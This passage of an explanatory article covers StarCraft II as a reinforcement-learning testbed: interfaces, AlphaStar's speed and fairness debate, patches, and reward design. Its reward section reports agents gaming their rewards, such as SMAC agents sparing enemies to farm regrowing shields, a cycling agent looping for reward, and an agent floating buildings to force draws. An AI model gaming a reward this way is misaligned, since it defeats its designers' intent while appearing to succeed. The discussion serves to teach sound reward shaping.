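# StarCraft II as a reinforcement-learning testbed, and the exploitable blind spots of agents trained in it

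## What is StarCraft II, and what does it ask of a learning agent?

StarCraft II is a science-fiction strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released for personal computers in 2010 as the sequel to StarCraft (1998). It has team modes and a story campaign, but tournament players and most researchers use the one-against-one game, in which two players start at different points on a map and try to destroy each other's bases. In August 2017, Blizzard and the AI laboratory DeepMind released tools that let learning programs play the game. Researchers have since used it as a testbed for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards.

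### How a game goes

Each player begins with a few workers, which gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas. The player spends these on more workers, on buildings that produce fighting units, and on research that unlocks stronger ones. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport* (Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with chess, where both sides start with a complete army. A StarCraft player has to build an army first, and must run the economy, command the troops and find out what the opponent is doing, all at once. Players don't take turns, so speed matters. They call running the economy "macro" and controlling individual units "micro".

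Before the game, each player picks one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. Each race has its own units and buildings, and the races also differ in how they produce an army. The Zerg grow their units through a central structure, while the other races build theirs in separate production buildings. Terran buildings can lift off the ground and move.

Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. The "fog of war" hides the rest, so players must send a unit to see what the opponent is building, which is called scouting. According to *Classic motor chunking theory fails to account for behavioural diversity and speed*, the screen also shows only one portion of the map in detail, with a rough picture of the whole on a miniature map in the corner.

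Early choices shape the rest of the game, which lasts about 11 minutes on average and can take an hour. A player who spends the opening minutes on workers will have a higher income and later a bigger army, but few soldiers in the meantime. An opponent who puts everything into early soldiers can attack before that bigger army is built (a "rush"), but is left with the smaller economy if the attack fails. No plan is best against all others, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) notes that the game's strategies form cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The right choice therefore depends on what the opponent is doing out of sight.

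### The same game as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, the program that plays is the agent, and the game is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, which may contain less than the full state of the game. It then takes an action, such as sending a group of soldiers to a point on the map, and the environment returns a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In practice the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

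The agent does not maximize the next reward but the return, the sum of all rewards still to come. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, the paper that introduced the research tools, define it in the standard way:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ·rₜ₊₂ + γ²·rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a full game of StarCraft II, the natural reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with zero at every step before the end. Only the final reward can contribute to the return, so the return is the result multiplied by γ once for every remaining step.

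This makes the length of the game a practical problem. Mathieu and colleagues put the average game at roughly 15,000 internal steps. A discount factor of γ = 0.999 reduces a reward's value by only about a tenth over 100 steps, but over 15,000 steps it reduces the value of a win to about 0.0000003. With γ = 0.9999, the win is worth about 0.22 at the start of the game. Designers can reduce the number of decisions by having the agent act less often, but they cannot eliminate the delay.

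An agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. But it practises only the situations those copies produce.

An agent can also learn by imitating people. StarCraft II saves each match as a replay, from which the game can reconstruct everything that happened. A network can learn from these replays to predict a player's next action based on what that player could see. Vinyals and colleagues trained networks this way on 800,000 human games. Imitation needs no reward, and it gives an agent a working idea of how to play before trial and error begins. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, combined the two methods, first imitating human games and then learning by playing against other agents.

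### Why researchers wanted it, and what makes it hard

When DeepMind and Blizzard announced their plans in November 2016, Fortune (2016) reported that StarCraft II's layered decisions and hidden information made it closer than chess or Go to practical problems such as planning logistics networks. The release announcement, *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* (Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds, 2017), gave more specific reasons for using the game in research, each of which is also a source of difficulty.

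Because StarCraft II hides information from players, an agent can't rely on the current observation alone. According to Mathieu and colleagues, researchers usually consider a memory of the last three frames sufficient for the Atari games used in much earlier work. In StarCraft II, an enemy building that a scout glimpsed in the third minute may determine what the agent should do in the eighth. The agent has to remember the building, guess what has happened since, and judge when scouting again is worth losing a unit.

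An agent can also have hundreds of units, and it has to choose which of them to command, what they should do and where. Vinyals and colleagues estimated that their 2017 interface allowed about 100 million actions at each step, compared with 18 in Atari. This makes exploration hard, because an agent that learns from wins has to win occasionally, and random commands almost never produce an army. The first baseline agents had not won a single full game against the easiest computer opponent after 600 million steps of training each.

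The delay between a decision and its result creates the credit assignment problem. After a defeat, the agent receives a single reward of −1 for thousands of decisions. A disastrous choice of building in the second minute and an excellent retreat in the tenth receive the same reward. The agent can learn to tell them apart only by playing a great many games, unless the designer adds intermediate rewards.

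Finally, the game had a large population of skilled human players, who supply replays to learn from and a standard of comparison that no researcher designed. Differences in speed make a fair comparison difficult, though. Vinyals and colleagues report that people typically make 30 to 300 actions per minute (APM), with professionals often spiking above 500. Many existing programs sustain thousands or even tens of thousands, according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). An agent may therefore win by clicking faster than any person could, which is poor evidence of good strategy.

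### The built-in AI

The easiest opponent to obtain is the game's built-in AI, which follows handwritten rules and has ten levels of difficulty, of which the top three cheat. The names of the levels often cause confusion because players and programmers see different ones. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists the players' names, and Docs.rs' *Enum sc2_proto::sc2api::Difficulty*, a reference page for programmers, lists the programmers' names. The StarCraft Wiki, a fan site, describes the cheats.

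| Level | Name in the game | Name in the programming interface | Unfair advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very Easy | VeryEasy | None |
| 2 | Easy | Easy | None |
| 3 | Medium | Medium | None |
| 4 | Hard | MediumHard | None |
| 5 | Harder | Hard | None |
| 6 | Very Hard | Harder | None |
| 7 | Elite | VeryHard | None |
| 8 | Cheater (Vision) | CheatVision | Sees the opponent's units |
| 9 | Cheater (Resources) | CheatMoney | Sees the opponent's units and gathers extra resources |
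| 10 | Cheater (Insane) | CheatInsane | Sees the opponent's units and gathers extra resources |

A win over the "very hard" AI can therefore mean a win over level 6 or level 7. Mathieu and colleagues use the programmers' name, so their "very_hard" opponent is the strongest one that doesn't cheat.

DeepMind placed the Elite level at around gold, the third of Blizzard's seven leagues for human players. Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, roughly equate levels 5 and 6 with entry-level and above-average human play. These estimates don't fit together well, since Elite is one level above level 6 and should not be weaker, so it seems safest to treat both as loose guides.

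The built-in AI is useful because it plays quickly, needs little computing power and behaves consistently across experiments. But Vinyals and colleagues warned from the start that its rules make its strategies "fairly narrow and thus easily exploitable". Wu and Hu tested against five set strategies, called timing, rush, power, macro and air. A scripted opponent does not adapt when it keeps losing to the same trick, so a learning agent can settle on whatever trick works.

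In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018), agents limited to two basic kinds of soldier came to favour the rush, which was enough for good results up to difficulty level 5. The best of the 2017 baseline agents trained on wins and losses could not win, but it learned to lift its Terran buildings out of the enemy's reach, and the easiest AI then struggled to finish the game within the 30-minute limit. We can't infer much from either result about how these agents would have fared against an opponent who could adapt.

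### The human ladder

Human players compete on the ladder, Blizzard's online ranking system. Each has a matchmaking rating (MMR), which the system uses to pair players of similar strength. MMR works much like the Elo rating in chess: it rises with wins and falls with losses, and beating a stronger opponent raises it more. The leagues, from lowest to highest, are Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Masters and Grandmaster. In Grandmaster, rank depends on MMR alone, and the bottom 5% drop out every day. In 2016, Blizzard made MMR visible to players and divided every league below Grandmaster into three tiers (*Patch 3.4*).

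Mathieu and colleagues report that MMR ranges from roughly 0 to 7,000, with the top 22% of players above 3,500. But the mean MMR was 3,789 in the replays that Vinyals and colleagues used in 2017, which they had not filtered by skill. The two groups used different versions of the game and may have counted players differently, so a rating is best compared with others from the same period.

MMR is a much better test of an agent than the built-in AI, because the opponents are varied and they think. But it still only summarizes results against the opponents the system supplied, so an agent that is decent at everything can have the same rating as one that is excellent at most things and hopeless at one.

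### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of situation that an otherwise strong agent handles badly and that an opponent can bring about. For example, if an agent won nearly every ground battle but had never learned to shoot at aircraft, a mediocre player could beat it by building a few flying units.

A generally weak agent loses to better players in many ways, and its rating reflects this. A blind spot, by contrast, can have almost no effect on an agent's rating until an opponent finds it. That opponent can then beat the agent repeatedly without being the better player overall.

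Competitive Pokémon, another game of hidden information, provides a real example. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), the strongest agent won all five games against an intermediate player and took games from an expert who had qualified for the world championships. According to the feedback, it played very well at first but noticeably worse in certain states, and strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row. This evidence is informal and comes from only a handful of players, but DeepMind described a similar pattern in StarCraft in 2019, remarking that professionals had found it easy to beat earlier AI systems by inventing ways to provoke their mistakes.

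### From the first interfaces to 2026

- 2009: Programmers gain access to the original StarCraft through BWAPI, an interface to its expansion Brood War. Annual competitions between bots, as players call such programs, follow.
- November 2016: DeepMind and Blizzard announce that they will open StarCraft II to researchers.
- 9 August 2017: They release the tools, including human replays and PySC2, DeepMind's Python interface between learning agents and the game.
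- 2019: DeepMind presents AlphaStar on 24 January. A second post, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), introduces a later version on 30 October. In the same year Samvelyan and colleagues publish the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each unit has its own agent.
- August 2023: Mathieu and colleagues publish a benchmark for agents that learn from human replays alone.
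- 2024: Ma and colleagues publish TextStarCraft II, which lets language models, the technology behind chatbots, play through written descriptions of the game.
- August 2025: *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) adds another StarCraft II benchmark for language models.
- September 2026: Language models turn up in the original game as well. They play it directly in the test by Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, and write bots for it in the one by McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, which still runs on BWAPI.
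- 15 October 2026: A second edition of the bot-writing test follows from McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*.

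## What does the agent see, and what can it do?

People play StarCraft II with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. A learning agent plays through an interface that turns the state of the game into numbers for the neural network and turns the network's output into commands. Researchers have built these interfaces in quite different ways, which affects how hard the game is to learn and whether an agent's win over a person is good evidence of strategic skill.

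### The 2017 tools

The tools that DeepMind and Blizzard released in 2017 form three layers. The bottom layer is the game program (the "binary"), which simulates the match. The middle layer, the StarCraft II API, is a programming interface that lets another program start a match, read observations, send commands and step through replays. The top layer, PySC2, packages the API for learning agents written in Python and fixes the format of their observations and actions. It also includes a few simple example agents and a viewer that shows people what an agent receives.

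An agent using PySC2 receives feature layers, which are grids of numbers that each describe one property of the map, instead of the three-dimensional picture on a player's monitor. One layer gives the type of unit at each point, another its remaining health, and others show terrain height or which areas the player can currently see. The "screen" layers cover the part of the map under the camera in detail, and the "minimap" layers cover the whole map coarsely.

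The researcher chooses the resolution of the feature layers. At 64 by 64, each layer has 4,096 cells. Vinyals and colleagues played the game through feature layers themselves and found that this resolution was enough for a person to pick out and control single Zerglings, which are small Zerg soldiers.

Some of these numbers are quantities, such as health, and others are only labels, such as unit type, so unit type 40 is not twice unit type 20. The 2017 agents therefore first converted each label into a set of learned numbers. They also took logarithms of quantities that can grow very large, such as minerals.

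The feature layers show the map from directly above, so every cell covers the same area of ground. A human player sees the map at an angle, so the agent sees a little more at the front of the view and a little less at the back. As a result, PySC2 can't fully reproduce some actions in human replays.

The agent separately receives information that has no location on the map, including the player's minerals and gas, details of the selected units, production queues and the passengers in transport vehicles. To look closely at another part of the map, the agent has to move the camera, which uses an action. Camera movements made up 43% of all human players' actions in the 2017 replays.

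### Commands as functions

To move a selected unit, a player might press M, hold Shift to add the order to a queue, and click on the destination. PySC2 combines these steps into one command:

move_screen(queued, screen)

An agent in PySC2 acts by calling one of about 300 functions. One of these, "move_screen", takes arguments that specify whether to queue the order and which point on the screen to move to. PySC2 has 13 types of argument, which range from a yes-or-no choice to a point on the map. Some functions, such as the one for doing nothing, take no arguments.

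Like a human player, the agent has to select a worker before telling it to build something, so even a simple building takes at least two commands. With each observation, PySC2 lists the functions that are currently available, much like the panel of buttons that human players see.

The 2017 agents acted once every 8 game frames. At the usual competitive speed of 22.4 frames per second, this is 168 actions per minute, which Vinyals and colleagues rounded to 180 and considered reasonable for an intermediate player. Acting less often also makes the learning problem shorter, because a game of 15,000 frames requires only about 1,900 decisions. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 applied once per decision, a win is worth about 0.15 at the start of the game. If the discount were applied at every frame, it would be worth almost nothing.

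### Choosing a rectangle

Players often select a group of units by dragging a rectangle around them. In PySC2, the agent has to choose whether to add these units to its current selection (2 options) and where to put two opposite corners (4,096 options each at 64 by 64). The number of possible commands is

2 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 33,554,432

A network with a separate output for every possible command would need about 33.6 million outputs for this one function. The network can instead choose the arguments separately. Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate with 64 possible values each, so this takes 2 + 64 + 64 + 64 + 64 = 258 outputs. Scoring every cell of the grid for each corner, which keeps the two coordinates together, takes 2 + 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,194.

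The chain rule of probability makes it possible to split up the choice without losing anything. If a⁰ is the function, a¹, a² and so on are its arguments, and s is what the agent has observed, then the probability of the whole command is

π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) · π(a¹ | a⁰, s) · π(a² | a⁰, a¹, s) · …

The network picks a function, then the first argument based on the function, then the second based on both. Researchers call this an autoregressive policy. Any order would be mathematically valid, but Vinyals and colleagues point out that choosing the function first is natural, because where to click depends on what the click is for.

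For their baseline agents, they used a simpler version in which each choice ignores the others:

π(a | s) = π(a⁰ | s) · π(a¹ | s) · π(a² | s) · …

A network that chooses each part of a command independently is easier to build, but the parts may not fit together. Suppose an agent has one group of soldiers at the top left of the screen and another at the bottom right, and selecting either group would be equally good. A sensible policy would draw a box around the first group half the time and around the second the other half. If the network chooses the box's two opposite corners independently, it will draw one of these boxes only half the time. The rest of the time, it will take one corner from each box and select both groups or the space between them. If it chooses all four coordinates independently, the chance that they all belong to the same box is only 1 in 8.

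The same thing happens between a function and its arguments. An attack should usually land on an enemy and a new building on empty ground, but a network that is considering both actions can't match the click to the function if it chooses the two independently.

Independent outputs can represent any single command, so they are enough for a policy that always makes the same choice in a given situation. They become a limitation when a policy needs to spread its probability over several good commands, as agents do while exploring or imitating human players who differ from one another. Spreading probability also makes an agent less predictable, which can be useful in a game of hidden information.

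### Ruling out illegal actions

Early in a game, most of the 300 functions are unavailable, and an agent that tried them all would waste a great deal of training. Designers therefore use a mask, which is a list with a 1 for every available function and a 0 for every other. The agent multiplies its probabilities by the mask and then rescales them to add up to 1:

π′(a⁰ | s) = m(a⁰) · π(a⁰ | s) / Σ m(b) · π(b | s)

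where the sum runs over all functions b. For example, if the network gives three functions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is unavailable, the other two become 0.6 and 0.4.

With the mask, the agent doesn't have to learn which actions are available, but it must still learn which are useful. In the 2017 agents, the mask covered only the choice of function, so an agent could choose a legal building command and then click on ground where the building would not fit. A narrower interface can have a more detailed mask. In the small battles of *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026), a unit may attack only living enemies within range.

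### The raw interface

The 2017 release also contained a "raw" interface, which gives the agent a list of every visible unit on the map with its type, owner, position, health and other properties. There are no grids and no camera, but the fog of war still applies. The agent commands units directly by their identification numbers, without selecting them first.

The raw interface is simpler and more precise, and people who write scripted bots tend to prefer it. Vinyals and colleagues gave several reasons for building PySC2 around the human interface instead. It makes human replays easier to learn from, and it doesn't require an unrealistic number of actions to control each unit. Blizzard also designed the game around the human interface, so a player's limited attention is part of what makes it interesting. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that using the raw interface is "cheating" in comparisons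 with people, because it offers significant additional information.

### Macro-actions

Another option is to give the agent larger actions. In 2018, Peng Sun and colleagues built TStarBot1, which chose from a list of macro-actions, handwritten routines that each carry out a whole task. A routine for constructing a building, for instance, can find a free worker, pick a site and give the order, so the network only has to select the routine.

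Macro-actions make exploration far easier, because a random sequence of them can produce something like an army. With them, Sun and colleagues' system beat the built-in AI even at its cheating levels. But the programmers who write them solve part of the game themselves, and the agent can't do anything that their routines leave out. If a routine always puts buildings in an exposed place, training won't move them, and an opponent who notices can target them every game.

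The written descriptions through which language models usually play are more abstract still.

### AlphaStar's final interface

DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to learn without handwritten routines. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the version that played on the human ladder in 2019. That version used the raw interface, but DeepMind added restrictions to make the interface more like a human player's.

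AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings and a coarse map of 128 by 128 cells. Its camera covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. Enemy units outside the camera's view appear on the list with only their position, their owner and whether the agent is seeing them now or remembering them. Cloaked enemies outside the view do not appear at all. AlphaStar has to move the camera to learn more, and it can place buildings only within the camera's view.

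Each command has six parts:

- the type of action
- the units that should carry it out
- the target, which is either a unit or a point on a 256 by 256 grid
- whether to queue the order
- whether to repeat it
- how long to wait before looking at the game again

AlphaStar can choose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 10⁸ in the 2017 interface. Much of the difference comes from the freedom to command any subset of units, since 20 units alone have about a million subsets. AlphaStar makes the choice manageable with an autoregressive policy, which decides on the parts of each action in sequence. A component called a pointer network picks from the list of units one at a time.

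Two delays and a limit on actions slow AlphaStar down. When it played people, network latency and computing time put about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. AlphaStar also decides in advance when it will next look at the game. It waited 370 milliseconds on average and sometimes several seconds, so it could miss the start of a surprise attack. A monitoring layer between the agent and the game allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds.

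### What the restrictions cost

To measure how much the camera mattered, DeepMind trained agents by imitation alone and tested them against the Elite built-in AI. The agent without a camera won 96% of its games and the one with a camera won 87%, so the camera roughly tripled the losses. The built-in AI is scripted, and the effect could be larger or smaller against people, who can attack in several places at once.

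DeepMind also trained agents with different limits on how fast they could act, from zero to twice the normal rate, and with no limit. It did this in a simplified setting with one map and only Protoss players, and rated the agents against a fixed set of varied opponents. With the normal limit, the agent reached an Elo rating of 1,540, on a scale where the built-in Elite AI scored 603 and a player that never acts scored 0.

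Lower limits on the agent's speed made it considerably weaker, but higher limits made it weaker too. The AlphaStar paper suggests that faster agents may have spent more of their training refining the control of individual units and less of it learning different strategies. DeepMind didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, restricting an agent's speed discourages it from relying on a single skill that some opponents could avoid, as well as making the contest fairer.

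The speed limit made no difference to agents trained only by imitation. This may be because they had learned from people and rarely tried to act faster than the limit allowed.

### Was it a fair fight?

The dispute over fairness began with an earlier version of AlphaStar, which in December 2018 won all ten of its games against the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, many viewers objected that the agent had won through speed and an unfair view of the map. The version that played on the ladder later that year had tighter restrictions.

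| | Matches of December 2018 | Ladder games of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View of the map | Everything outside the fog of war at once | Full detail only within the camera |
| Limit on actions | Looser | 22 non-duplicate actions in five seconds |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss only | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |

DeepMind initially defended AlphaStar by saying that it acted no faster than a person. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) checked this claim against the replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and 495 to MaNa's 615 over their fastest five seconds.

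But MaNa reached his peak action rate early in the game, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the middle of a battle, while moving units separately, concentrating fire on the weakest enemies and using special abilities. Even when a human's burst of actions is useful, it can be easier than it looks. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which the top player Serral reached 600 actions per minute, partly by holding down a key to repeat the same production order.

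Korzekwa then compared peak speeds in combat, using AlphaStar's five games against MaNa and 15 games between professionals. The professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute, and he doubted that any exceeded 450 once he discounted repeated clicks and orders to the base. One professional won with a peak of only 215. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa, and it made no stray clicks. Six times, it stayed above 500 for more than five seconds.

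AlphaStar's view of the map also gave it an advantage, because it spent no actions on looking around and could control units in several places at once. In January 2019, MaNa beat an early version that had to use a camera, although that version had also received only half as much training.

Korzekwa concludes that speed probably decided the matches, but that this is harder to prove than many critics assumed. It is hard to tell how much strategy an agent would need to make up for slower play, or how much its speed made up for poor strategy. The measurements do seem enough to show that average actions per minute is a poor test of fairness, because an agent can save its actions for a battle and use every one of them well.

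The 2019 restrictions answer much of this criticism. Twenty-two actions in five seconds is 264 per minute, which falls within Korzekwa's range for professionals in combat. The comparison is rough because the game and DeepMind's limit count actions differently. By the game's count, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute on the ladder, depending on the race it played, while its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317. AlphaStar's peaks ranged from 621 to 1,192, and the human peaks from 890 to 4,199. A person can't make 4,199 separate decisions in a minute, so the highest human figures probably come from players holding down keys.

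Unlike a human player, AlphaStar could still select any set of units anywhere on the map, and it received facts that people have to infer or remember, such as when an enemy unit's weapon would be ready to fire again. It could target locations more accurately than a person outside the camera view, but less accurately within it. Limiting the number of actions also doesn't prevent a computer from carrying out a series of unrelated actions without a mistake.

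DeepMind developed the restrictions with professional players and Blizzard employees, and the AlphaStar paper acknowledges that there is no generally accepted standard of fairness for such matches. TLO, who had lost to the earlier version, said that the new one felt "very fair" and that its control no longer seemed superhuman. He also noticed that it could miss things when he attacked several places at once. His opinion is informed, but he was by then a member of the team and an author of the paper.

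The ladder games are therefore much better evidence of strategic ability than the ten wins of December 2018. We still can't tell how AlphaStar would have ranked with human perception and motor control.

### Speed, randomness and Linux

The speed of the game limits how fast an agent can learn, whatever the interface. Vinyals and colleagues measured that speed in 2017, using 64 by 64 feature layers and one action every 8 frames. On a full map, a single copy of the game ran at 200 to 700 steps per second, compared with 22.4 in normal play. At that rate, an average game of 15,000 steps would take 21 to 75 seconds. On one of the small practice maps that came with PySC2, the game ran at 1,600 to 2,000 steps per second.

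Acting less often saves some computing time because the program draws fewer observations, but acting less than once every 8 frames saves little more, since most of the time then goes into simulating the game. Training takes so many game steps that researchers need to run many copies in parallel. Each 2017 baseline agent trained for 4.8 billion steps. Even spread over 64 copies, the simulation alone would take roughly one to four days at the speeds above. AlphaStar's training ran 16,000 matches at a time for each of its 12 agents, for 44 days.

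The game is mostly deterministic, so the same commands usually produce the same result. The main exceptions are small random variations in weapon speed and in the order the game updates its units. Researchers can remove or reduce these by setting a random seed, which makes an experiment easier to repeat. A fixed seed also makes it easier for an agent to memorize a sequence of commands that beats a scripted opponent only under that seed, so it is safer to test the agent on other seeds.

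The API works with the ordinary game on Windows and Mac, but for Linux Blizzard provided only what Vinyals and colleagues call a "limited headless build", which has no display. Large computing clusters generally run Linux, so researchers who need thousands of matches depend on this build and on Blizzard to update it when the game changes.

### When the game changes

Blizzard regularly releases patches that change the strength of units, the cost of buildings and the set of maps. AlphaStar learned from replays of versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 and then played people on version 4.9.3. Blizzard had also changed the ladder's maps a few weeks before the test. Instead of retraining AlphaStar, DeepMind had it play only on the four of the seven maps that it had trained on. It still reached Grandmaster, so it could evidently handle small changes to the rules. But its rating doesn't show how well it would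 have played on an unfamiliar map.

A much larger change came in 2026, when a patch cut each player's starting workers from 12 to 8, according to Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Patch Notes*. The patch also introduced new maps and changed the amount of minerals and gas at each base. Accounts differ on whether it went live in late May or June. About a week later, a hotfix cut the gas in a standard geyser from 2,500 to 2,000, below the 2,250 it held before 5.0.16, according to Blizzard's *StarCraft II 5.0.16 Hotfix Patch Notes*.

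Neither set of notes covers research, but some consequences are fairly clear. The game reconstructs a replay by simulating the match again, so it needs the rules the match was played under. In a game that starts with 8 workers, the commands from an older replay would soon refer to workers that don't exist. Old replays should therefore remain useful only to researchers who also keep the old version of the game.

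An agent trained under the old rules might still run on the new version, but its opening would no longer suit the starting conditions. For example, a Terran or Protoss player used to begin with 12 workers and enough supply for 15, and so could add three more before raising the limit. Under 5.0.16, the player begins with 8 and can add five. An agent that has learned to raise its supply limit at a certain moment will do so at the wrong time, with a smaller income than it had in training. AlphaStar would be particularly vulnerable to this because its training encouraged it to follow human build orders, which DeepMind defined as the first 20 units and buildings of a game.

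The patch also gave several transport units a new command to load nearby units, which an older list of actions would not contain. In every game, a change to the starting position puts the agent in a situation it has never practised, which an opponent would otherwise have to work to bring about.

The new rules proved unpopular, and on 30 September 2026 Blizzard announced that version 5.0.17 would revert most of the balance changes to their 5.0.15 state, while keeping the bug fixes and new maps. Marczewski (2026), in *Blizzard jednak się opamiętał i cofnął kontrowersyjną zmianę*, treats the reduced number of workers as one of the changes being undone. Blizzard put the new version on a public test server first and planned a general release a few days later. Kicevski (2026), in *Most of StarCraft II's 2026 Balance Overhaul Is Being Reversed*, notes that the announcement left it unclear what would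 happen to some other changes, and that Blizzard was already working on another patch. Two experiments from 2026 may therefore have used substantially different games, even if both papers just call the environment StarCraft II.

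## How is the agent rewarded, and how does the reward go wrong?

The 2017 tools offer two ways of rewarding an agent in a full game. One uses the result of the game (+1, 0 or −1), which Vinyals and colleagues describe as the reward they really care about. The other uses the Blizzard score, a running total that human players see only after the match. The tools provide the score at every step, so a researcher can use each change in it as a reward.

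The score adds up a player's unspent minerals and gas, researched upgrades, and units and buildings, including those under construction. The numbers below are invented to show how the score treats some common events.

| Event | Unspent resources | Units, buildings and upgrades | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | – |
| Workers mine 200 minerals | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | +200 |
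| Player spends 150 on a building | 150 | 1,150 | 1,300 | 0 |
| Player loses a soldier worth 50 | 150 | 1,100 | 1,250 | −50 |
| Player destroys an enemy building worth 400 | 150 | 1,100 | 1,250 | 0 |

The score counts only what the player owns, so destroying the enemy's property earns nothing. Spending doesn't change the score because it only turns one kind of wealth into another. The score is attractive as a reward because it changes throughout the game, so an agent doesn't have to wait thousands of steps for feedback. Vinyals and colleagues say that it correlates with winning "to some extent".

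### What the first agents learned

Vinyals and colleagues trained Terran agents with each reward on a tournament map, against the easiest built-in AI, which also played Terran. Games that reached the 30-minute limit counted as draws. They tried a network adapted from earlier work on Atari games, one that preserves the map's layout when choosing where to click, and a version of the second with memory. They ran 100 experiments per method with different training settings, and none produced an agent that could win.

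The agent that avoided defeat by lifting its buildings used the spatial network without memory and was trained on game results, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its average reward is therefore its probability of winning minus its probability of losing, so if it never wins, it can improve only by losing less often. Drawing every game instead of losing every game raises the average from −1 to 0. To win, the agent would have to land its buildings, train an army, find the enemy and destroy everything. An unfinished attempt earns no more than a draw and makes a loss more likely, so training pushes the agent back towards keeping its buildings in the air.

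Counting a draw as −1 wouldn't have solved the problem, because every game would then have earned the same reward and the agent would have had nothing to learn from.

Most agents trained on the Blizzard score kept their first workers mining and built nothing. The workers mine from the start, so an agent earns a steady reward by leaving them alone. A random command is more likely to interrupt the mining than to improve it, and an interruption soon lowers the reward. A new building adds nothing to the score when the agent spends resources on it.

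An agent can raise its score more by buying workers than by leaving its existing ones alone, because buying a worker doesn't lower the score and the new worker gathers minerals for the rest of the game. The agents therefore did badly even on their own reward, probably because they rarely stumbled on the commands that would have expanded their economy.

Even with better training, the score would have been a poor goal. An agent that maximized the score would build a huge economy and an army to protect it, but would have no reason to finish the game. Destroying the last enemy building earns no points and prevents the agent from scoring any more.

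### Rewards that an agent can collect again and again

Designers often add intermediate rewards to the reward for the final result, which is called reward shaping. It can help a great deal. In *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) note that the full-game agents of 2018 did better with a handcrafted reward than with wins and losses alone. Panda and colleagues also use shaping in a smaller task, Two-Bridge, where they combine rewards for movement, combat and the final result.

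An agent may find a way to collect the intermediate rewards without making progress. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an example from the small battles of SMAC. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields, but Protoss shields grow back over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover, and then damage the shields again.

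Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing the enemy at once earns 150, but the agents can earn another 50 each time the shields recover. Delaying the kill to collect this extra reward is reward hacking, or collecting the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an older case in which designers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius because, like the SMAC agents, it gained reward each time it returned to where it started.

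### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without creating such loops. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be a rough estimate of how good the position is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

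F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a better position earns a reward, and moving back costs one. Without discounting (γ = 1), a loop earns exactly zero.

To see why this works, add up the extra rewards over a game that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, discounting each in the usual way:

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ·[γ·Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿ·Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

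Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the designer sets the final state's potential to zero, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

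Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, only extra rewards of this form are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

This method could repair the SMAC reward if the potential were the negative of the enemies' total health and shields. With γ = 1, the agents in the example would still earn 50 for removing the shields but lose 50 when the shields grew back.

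The choice of potential affects how quickly an agent learns and which policy it has reached when training stops, neither of which the theorem covers. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the return the best policy would earn from each state, which suggests that designers should try to approximate it. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, including the opponent. In self-play the opponent changes, so shaping can affect what the agent practises against.

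### Does the Blizzard score pass the test?

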